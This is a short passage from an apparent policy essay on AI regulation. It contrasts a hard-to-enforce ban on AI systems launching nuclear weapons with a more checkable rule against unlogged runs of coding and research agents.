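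A ban can be worthwhile even if it is hard to enforce. A government might reasonably forbid AI systems from launching nuclear weapons even if inspectors could rarely verify compliance, because one failure could kill millions of people and even a well-run monitor might respond too late. The case for a complete ban is weaker for the coding and research agents that companies already use every day. For these agents, a rule against unlogged runs would give inspectors something they could check without first agreeing on what autonomy means.
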